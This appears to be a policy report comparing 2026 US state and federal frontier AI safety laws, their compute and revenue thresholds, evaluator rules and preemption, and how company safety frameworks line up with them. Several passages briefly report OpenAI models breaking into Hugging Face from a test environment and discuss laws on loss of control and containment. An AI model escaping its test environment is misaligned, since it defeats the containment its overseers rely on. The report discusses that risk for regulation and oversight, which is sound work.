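When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, the RAISE Act drew AI money to both sides of the Manhattan primary. Fortune's *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Bores.

Anthropic's spending is evidence of what the company wanted, but spending by "OpenAI's backers" does not establish OpenAI's position. Leading the Future, the political committee that made Bores its first target, drew its early funding from the investor Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave personally, and OpenAI itself had expressed support for the RAISE Act in December. Andreessen Horowitz's involvement is less surprising because the firm had also campaigned against SB 1047.

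The spending is weak evidence of donors' positions on compute thresholds. A donor might have opposed Bores because of the law's fines rather than its compute threshold, and a donor who supported him did not necessarily support every clause of the law he sponsored.

### Illinois's SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic first clashed in Illinois over a different bill, SB 3444, which dealt with liability for catastrophes caused by AI. Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Their dispute was about liability, so a different compute threshold would not have settled it.

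SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds yearly independent audits, stronger internal channels for whistleblowers, and a ban on cities and counties regulating AI. The maximum fines match New York's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That is two years before the start date of the audits that California's legislators considered in 2025 and then removed.

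An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework and made the disclosures the law requires. The audit should reveal when a company breaks its commitments, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing in California, but it will not identify commitments that are too weak. If a framework says only that the company will "consider" testing for biological risks, the company can pass the audit without doing any such testing, as long as it considered it.

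By August 2026, OpenAI was recommending the Illinois law to other states. In 2024 it had argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government, and in 2025 it had asked California to accept EU or federal commitments instead. Having failed to prevent state laws, the company now wanted them to be alike. The Illinois law was the strictest of the three enacted, so OpenAI was not simply asking for the weakest one.

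Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states with these laws, Illinois, California and New York, account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). John Bailey, who compares the laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

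The shared threshold may not last. California's first recommended changes are due by January 1, 2027, but New York's office will not publish its first report and any recommended changes until 2028. Each legislature would then have to act separately. If California raised its threshold first, a model could be exempt there but covered in New York.

### What the Massachusetts Senate passed

State Senator Barry Finegold's earlier bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), already used the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The Senate included a new version of these rules in a $575.4 million economic development package that it passed just after midnight on July 24, 2026 (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The most demanding duties came from an amendment by Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Legislature's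 *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which added substantially to the duties of large frontier developers but left the definition of such developers unchanged.

| | New York | Illinois | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Yearly audit of compliance, and an evaluation of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days |
| Other main additions to SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statements, fees | Stronger whistleblower channels, no local AI rules | Public risk reports at least every 180 days |
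| Start | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Not enacted |

A developer's risk report would have to cover the models it has released and any internal model that is materially more capable than those. It would describe how each type of catastrophe might happen, what the company has done to prevent it and how much risk remains. It would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

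An outside evaluator would then make an independent assessment, with access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents, and could question the company. Besides the usual catastrophic risks, it would assess whether the models can automate AI research and whether that makes the risks harder to control. It would also say where it disagreed with the company's own report, and publish its findings within 30 days of delivering them. The company could pay the evaluator market rates, but could not make payment depend on the result.

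A company must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report and have an evaluation at least every 120 days. If it publishes a report every 180 days, the evaluations tied to those reports will be at least 150 days apart, so it needs another one in between, for a total of about four a year. A company that published a new report every 120 days would need only three.

Representative Cusack proposed a version in the House, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, with reports and evaluations due less often, every 180 days. It kept the compute threshold at 10^26 but defined a large frontier developer differently, as one with over $500 million in revenue from AI, or one that had spent over $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year.

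The spending test, which resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, improves on California's rule because it would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Counting only revenue from AI, however, would exclude some companies that California covers. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained one frontier model for its own use would be a large frontier developer in California, but not under Cusack's rule unless its AI business or research budget was very large. The House passed its economic development bill on July 8 without any of these provisions.

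### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed

Anthropic called the Massachusetts Senate's text "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The company generally argued that states should adopt stricter rules as long as there is no federal standard. It had made much the same case for SB 1047 in 2024, but with more reservations. It worried then that auditors would bring back prescriptive rules, but the Massachusetts text gives outsiders a much larger role than SB 1047 did.

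OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the legislature's negotiators on August 18 and 19, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). It argued mainly that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks that worried legislators, and that different state rules would cause confusion. Donnie Fowler, the company's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

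The argument about delay is weaker than it sounds. Rush's amendment does not make a company wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come from a company's own decision to wait for the findings, which might be a good reason to have the evaluation, or from the staff time that evaluators take up. The staff time is a real drawback, because the people who can answer an evaluator's questions are often the ones preparing the next release.

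Fowler's warning about confusion is also only partly right. The proposal includes a yearly compliance audit similar to Illinois's, so a company would mostly add a second kind of review rather than face contradictory ones. The states also use the same threshold and revenue test, so a company would not be confused about whether the laws covered it.

OpenAI could have made a better objection to the timetable. Audits and evaluations start on January 1, 2027 for companies that already qualify, but the first risk report is not due until 180 days after the act takes effect, so an evaluator might have to review a report that does not exist yet. The attorney general would also have a year to publish a plan with qualification standards for evaluators, who could complete several evaluations before then. Cusack's version, which would have started evaluations in July 2027, would have reduced both problems.

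OpenAI does not seem to oppose outside evaluation as such. In September it endorsed California's SB 813, which would require independent risk assessments. It may have responded differently to the Massachusetts legislation because of how often assessments happen and what evaluators can see. Its criticism there focused on the frequency and depth of evaluation, which are unrelated to compute.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed the proposal and that safety groups sided with Anthropic. Google's reasons are less well known than OpenAI's. In Brussels in 2023, it opposed mandatory outside testing because of trade secrets and a shortage of qualified testers, and both objections would apply here. The Massachusetts text partly addresses the concern about trade secrets by letting a company restrict copying and require evaluators to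 work on its premises. The concern about a shortage of testers is harder to dismiss, since a handful of companies would each need several evaluations a year.

### Where the proposal stands

The Senate and House appointed negotiators on July 30 to reconcile their versions of the package. They had not finished by December 3, when the House's chief negotiator, Representative Michlewitz, said legislators might not complete all 12 bills then in negotiation. Senator Rodrigues was more optimistic (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Governor Maura Healey, who is trying to attract AI companies to the state, left the AI rules out of her original proposal and would have to approve them. The bill expires with the session if the two chambers do not pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

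## Federal proposals written by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law on frontier AI in June 2026. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the main parts of the state laws and then preempt them, and it named no compute threshold. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure, combined with a financial test. In October, a bill leaked that Anthropic had drafted for members of Congress. Safety advocates attacked the duties it would impose and its preemption clause, while the investor David Sacks attacked the threshold.

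In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones. The 2026 proposals all combined preemption of state laws with federal rules.

President Trump signed an executive order in early June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. Participating developers share a model before release so agencies can check it for national security and cybersecurity risks. Developers can decline, so the order imposes no requirements based on compute.

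### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states try out rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure their model weights, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large frontier developers would also need a yearly independent audit. California, New York or Illinois already required most of this, and OpenAI described their laws as a foundation that Congress should build on.

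The blueprint gives no FLOP, revenue or spending figure. It refers to "the most capable frontier models" and to developers above "specified capability thresholds" without defining either. However, all three state laws define "large frontier developers" by 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. If Congress copied those laws, as OpenAI recommended, it would probably copy their compute threshold too. OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted the existing threshold for the duties that states already impose, while preferring capability thresholds for some new federal ones.

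The main new duty for developers of the most capable models would be to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, test those models before public release. This requirement would begin after CAISI had hired experts and gained access to classified computing. CAISI would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

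This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom, in which the company gave a voluntary testing agreement as a reason to excuse companies from state rules. But it is much weaker than the licenses Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023, because a regulator can refuse a license.

Under the capability thresholds OpenAI prefers, a developer would have to test its own model to find out whether it had to send the model to CAISI. Google's 2023 proposal in Brussels had the same weakness. OpenAI's text would allow compute to be used as the first filter, but OpenAI does not propose this.

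The missing figure also affects how many models CAISI would have to evaluate. By Epoch AI's May 2026 count, it would have had three at a threshold of 10^26 and about 18 at 10^25. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty, even if the delay was due to a shortage of staff or hardware. If CAISI had funding for only three evaluations, many of the 18 models might be released without one.

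OpenAI proposed in its blueprint that companies report incidents "involving deployed models". That wording may not cover an incident the next month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

Commentators mostly asked why OpenAI had written the blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An obvious commercial reason is that the federal framework, once in place, would preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", though states could still regulate subjects such as youth protection and electricity. A state law addressing those risks would be preempted even if federal law contained no similar duty. The clause could therefore have displaced the Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months, which OpenAI opposed that summer.

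### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) set out its rule on who should have duties in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic said it based the thresholds on its current understanding of how much training a dangerous model requires. It published no calculation showing which dangerous ability appears at 10^25 FLOP, so Hooker's objection to unexplained thresholds applies too. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case "it may make sense" to introduce a capability threshold. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

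Anthropic now wanted a threshold of 10^25, the figure the EU already used. This was a new position for Anthropic in the United States, where it had accepted a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, in both California bills.

The duties were heavier than California's. Covered companies would publish a risk report every six months and regularly engage an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it. Anthropic worried that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government rate evaluators, assign highly rated ones at random, and explore licensing for evaluators.

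Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supported giving the government a legal power to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. This power would go beyond existing law and the proposals then in Congress. The framework offered several versions of it. In one, an agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little access. It could also act if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency might impose penalties itself or have to ask a court to impose them.

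This was a large change from July 2024, when Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm had occurred. In an essay released with the framework, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them. By 2026, Anthropic evidently thought testing had improved enough to support enforcement, though it admitted that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist.

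### How the scope rules apply to three kinds of developer

Three hypothetical developers show how Anthropic's rule differs from SB 53. The first is a large laboratory, the second a well-funded start-up with little revenue, and the third a small firm that distills a strong model cheaply. Whether Anthropic's rule covers the start-up depends on its spending, so the table shows it at two levels:

| Developer | Largest model | AI revenue per year | AI research and development per year | Anthropic's rule | SB 53 |
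|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $8 billion | $12 billion | All duties | All duties |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $300 million | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up after a large investment | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $1.2 billion | All duties | No duties |
| Distilling firm | 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | $20 million | No duties | No duties |

The start-up's compute is twice Anthropic's threshold, but that alone does not give it any duties. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, while the spending test requires over $1 billion a year. Small companies are therefore exempt mainly because of the financial test, while the compute threshold mainly exempts large companies that don't train big models, such as a software firm that earns $2 billion from products built on other companies' AI.

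For the same reason, the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matters less in Anthropic's rule than it seems. At those prices, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 7 percent of a billion-dollar research budget, so many companies that meet the spending test could afford to cross either threshold. The lower threshold would still leave less doubt about borderline cases such as Anthropic itself, because outsiders could not confirm that it had crossed 10^26.

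Neither rule covers the distilling firm, however capable its model is. Even if the firm fine-tuned an open model that another company had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, would count only the firm's own compute. Anthropic's text does not specify how to count the compute another company used to train the original model, but the firm would not meet the financial test anyway.

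A capability threshold might cover the distilling firm, but only if it replaced both the compute threshold and the financial test. Anthropic did not specify whether it would replace both. If the financial test remained, a firm with 20 employees and a model able to help make biological weapons would still have no duties under the framework.

Anthropic's proposed rule handles distillation better when a large laboratory does it, because the laboratory's risk reports would cover every model it offers to outside users, including small distilled ones. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

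### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but adds a $50 million revenue test even for the basic duties. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). It keeps the compute threshold, drops the revenue test for the basic duties and creates two higher levels.

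The scope rules differ most for a company with a lot of investment and few customers. Suppose the start-up above, now spending $1.2 billion a year on AI, trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations and still earns $10 million a year:

| Rule | Compute threshold | Financial tests | Duties of the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | Basic duties |
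| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | All duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | Over $50 million in yearly revenue for any duty, over $500 million for the heavier ones | None |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending for the "large" level; more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion for the "very large" level | Basic duties |

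The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to spare small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to AI investment focused the bill on a handful of companies. But a company has only the basic duties unless it meets both the spending test and the revenue test. The start-up would have only those duties even after spending $3.6 billion, because it would have earned only $30 million in 36 months. Anthropic's rule avoids this gap because either revenue or spending is enough.

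The FRONTIER Act's basic duties are at least more useful than those in California's SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to describe its risk assessments when it releases a new model, which SB 53 requires only of large ones. "Large" developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they followed it. "Very large" developers would need continuing assessments by an organization the government had licensed to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

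Unlike SB 53, the bill would probably also have covered the Hugging Face hack, because it would count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

The FRONTIER Act's procedure for updating its thresholds has a serious flaw because a Commerce Department official could raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If the compute needed for a given result halved each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. That is still above Anthropic's threshold but far below the FRONTIER Act's, which only Congress could lower.

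Some companies objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Readers worried about AI risk were more favorable, and one who reviewed the whole text for *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* considered it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. The House Democratic commission on AI found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

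### Anthropic's leaked bill and the dispute over 10^25

On October 16, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating to members of Congress. Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded on X the next day by asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups.

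His first point is right, as Epoch AI's count shows, and Microsoft had made it about the EU's threshold in 2025.

His prediction about start-ups depends on whether the draft kept the financial test. If compute were the only condition, the law could cover many start-ups, since they could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. With the test, a start-up would have no duties until it earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research, however cheap computing became. Some successful start-ups would reach those amounts, but most Silicon Valley companies would not.

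The published accounts do not settle whether the draft kept the June framework's financial test. 24/7 Wall St. mentions only the 10^25 figure, but the draft may have had other conditions. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese article about the leak, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as putting the framework's recommendations into practice. The financial test therefore probably survived, but this description is not proof, because the draft departed from the framework in other ways.

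陈 estimates that the June rule would cover five companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon would also easily meet the financial test, so whether the rule covered them would depend on how much compute they used to train their own models. 陈 also suspects that established companies could comply most cheaply, while newcomers would face an expensive "ticket" to enter the market. The financial test reduces this problem, because a newcomer would not have to pay for compliance until it was very large.

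### Blocking a dangerous model

Safety advocates objected to different parts of the draft. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act and concluded that Anthropic's version was weaker:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| What justifies a suspension | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control |
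| Who can be an evaluator | Organizations with a government license | Organizations that register and certify themselves |
| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No specific ban | Banned |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives the most detailed criticism. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a court, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

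The draft's test concerns damage that a model threatens to cause, not damage it has already caused, so 陈's observation that no publicly known AI incident has reached that level of damage is less decisive than it sounds. The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures, and makes its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The main difference between the draft and the Act is therefore who decides whether to restrict a model and how quickly.

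Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days and a final order of up to 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits reduce the risk of abuse, but even a 45-day suspension of a company's main product could be very expensive.

Anthropic had some reason to worry about giving one official that power. Hashim describes it as a target of a "capricious executive branch". Requiring a court order is a reasonable protection against political misuse, and the June framework had listed it as an option. But the framework had also suggested temporary orders or faster lawsuits for imminent risks, and it would have let the government act on an evaluator's findings. The October draft gave those findings much less weight. Where a delay could lead to many deaths,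 the FRONTIER Act's order of events is safer because the government can suspend the model first and defend its decision soon afterwards.

Anthropic retreated more clearly on rules for evaluators. In June, it had warned about companies shopping for lenient evaluators and suggested licensing them. Its October draft included no standards or licenses for evaluators and did not let the Commerce Department set standards. Bullock, the legal researcher who analyzed the 2024 reporting rule, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft did bar developers from making an evaluator's pay depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the next time.

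The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few areas. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. The draft would also require evaluators who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act requires of its licensed organizations.

Anthropic at first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, the company called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, but he did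 not announce a change to the 10^25 threshold.

### What preemption would do to the thresholds

Preemption makes the details of a federal scope rule more important, because a company that falls outside the federal law might then have no duties at all. Without preemption, it may still have duties under SB 53.

The June discussion draft would have prevented states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to most affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have lost its basic duties in California and gained no federal ones, because its revenue was below the draft's $50 million threshold.

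The states would have kept their power over how people use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), critics thought development was the stage that mattered most for safety. The distinction between use and development is also hard to apply. For example, a state might require chatbots to refuse certain requests from children, and a company might have to retrain its model to comply. A court would then have to decide whether the state was regulating use or development.

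The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, which are fewer subjects than the June draft would cover. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. It mentions no expiry date, so the preemption could last much longer than the June draft's. The bill would also remove some duties. For example, a retailer with $50 billion in sales that had trained one frontier model for $200 million would have SB 53's heavier duties today, but only the basic federal ones under the bill.

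Anthropic's position on preemption changed twice in six months. In June it said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Even then, it wanted preemption to be narrow and not affect lawsuits under state law. The October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier safety without meeting that standard, since it lacked any way to ensure that evaluators were competent. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

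On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a more demanding federal law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. Amodei wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, and would allow at most very narrow preemption of state rules on matters the federal law already covered. He had been much harsher about the October draft. He thought it showed that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

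Amodei's essay is closer to the June framework than to the leaked bill. It also widens the disagreement with OpenAI, whose blueprint treats a single national standard as one of the main benefits of a federal law. Both companies wanted Congress to act and opposed giving AI companies blanket protection from liability. They disagreed over whether states could add stricter rules afterwards, as they had in Massachusetts.

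### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee vote that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. The existing text would require a company to report a loss of control, and the containment rules would aim to prevent one.

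Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of September 17, none of the AI bills that cleared a House committee over the summer had reached a full House vote. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

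## Whether the companies' positions matched their own safety plans

Before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Their lobbying rarely contradicted these plans on compute. Only Google told legislators that compute was a bad trigger and then used a form of it itself. Their lobbying conflicted more with the plans on enforcement, because companies opposed several laws that would have bound them to promises they had already made.

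Three tests separate these issues:

- The trigger test: does the company use compute as a trigger in its own plan?
- The overlap test: did the law ask for what the plan already promises?
- The enforcement test: did the company accept that someone outside it could act if it broke the promise?

A company is inconsistent if its safety plan relies on compute as a measure while it tells legislators that the measure is useless, or if it opposes a law that mainly repeats its own promises. Opposing a duty that its plan never mentioned is not enough to make it inconsistent. Companies with vague plans pass these tests most easily because they have made few specific statements to contradict.

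### How the first plans used compute

All three early plans used effective compute to decide when to test a model again. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using methods twice as efficient as its old ones, the model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much to get the same result. A company can estimate effective compute by measuring how well the model predicts unfamiliar text and using scaling laws to work out the equivalent compute.

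Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a draft from December 2023, said the company would test as often as necessary to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, said only that the company was "aiming" to test after every sixfold rise.

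| Plan | Rise in effective compute that calls for new tests | Next test after a model at 5 × 10^25 | Tests on the way to 10^27 | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold | 1 × 10^26 | 4 | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | 2 × 10^26 | 2 | Every three months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | 3 × 10^26 | 1 | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |

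Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold rise in compute meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. This follows from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. If a developer increases N and D by the same factor, each has to grow by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

Anthropic explained how its testing schedule would keep it from overshooting a dangerous level of capability. It wanted its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the compute needed to reach that level. Suppose models become dangerous at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the warning should come at 5 × 10^25. If Anthropic tests a model just below the warning point, it finds nothing alarming and tests again after a fourfold increase in compute, just below 2 × 10^26. The second test gives the warning while compute is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

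Google DeepMind had the same sixfold buffer but also a sixfold interval between tests. In this example, its next test could come just below 3 × 10^26, with almost no margin left. The critical essay *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* describes the buffer as a way to ensure that no model reaches a dangerous level before the next test. The compute schedule alone could barely ensure this, so the framework relied heavily on the three-month rule.

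That rule would usually have applied first anyway. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, as Heim and Koessler reported, and algorithms become twice as efficient each year, effective compute grows eightfold a year. It doubles in four months, quadruples in eight and grows sixfold in a little over ten. The compute trigger at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore have mattered mainly when a company made an unusually large jump in effective compute.

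### How these triggers differ from a legal threshold

A legal threshold is the same for every developer, while the triggers in the companies' plans depended on what each company had built before. If a developer's best model had 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and its next one had 9 × 10^26, the increase would be less than twofold, so none of the three intervals would require new tests. SB 53 would cover both models if their actual training compute was also above 10^26 FLOP.

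A company's policy can also require tests for a model that the law does not cover. If a developer makes its methods four times more efficient and then trains another model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it has quadrupled its effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required new tests, but SB 53 would not apply to the model. In this respect the companies' triggers were better than the law's, because they accounted for improvements in algorithms, the main reason fixed thresholds go out of date.

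The effective-compute thresholds in the companies' safety plans would have worked badly as law. A new company has no earlier model to compare with, and each developer would calculate effective compute using its own choice of test and baseline. A regulator would have to learn a good deal about the company's methods to check the result. A FLOP count is cruder, but two companies that follow the same counting rules should get comparable results.

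A developer could therefore use effective compute in its own plan and still reasonably doubt that 10^26 operations was the right threshold for a statute. The developer would have a harder time arguing that growth in compute was no reason to test a model, because it treated such growth as a reason to test in its own plan.

### What became of the compute triggers

Anthropic found its first schedule difficult to follow. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one area of risk to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The company judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. It kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the specific buffer and lengthened the three-month interval to six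 months.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first ran automated tests in the relevant subjects. Either the fourfold rise or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods led to a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities. If neither condition applied, the company did not have to test further, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

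The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the compute trigger. The version effective from July 8, 2026 requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. It also requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. At eightfold annual growth, effective compute rises about 2.8 times in six months, so the regular report should normally arrive before a fourfold rise would have required one. Losing the trigger matters more when a model improves suddenly, because Anthropic now decides what counts as significant, with no numerical threshold that others could hold it to.

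The policy still uses effective compute to describe the speed of AI progress. Anthropic uses this measure to explain one of its capability thresholds, the point at which AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In one example, compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would rise about 81-fold over the same period.

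OpenAI replaced its draft Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and also moved toward basing decisions on capability. A year later it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. That document applies to the models those rules cover, so it depends on their compute thresholds. OpenAI contrasts it with the Preparedness Framework, which "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework remains the basis for its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

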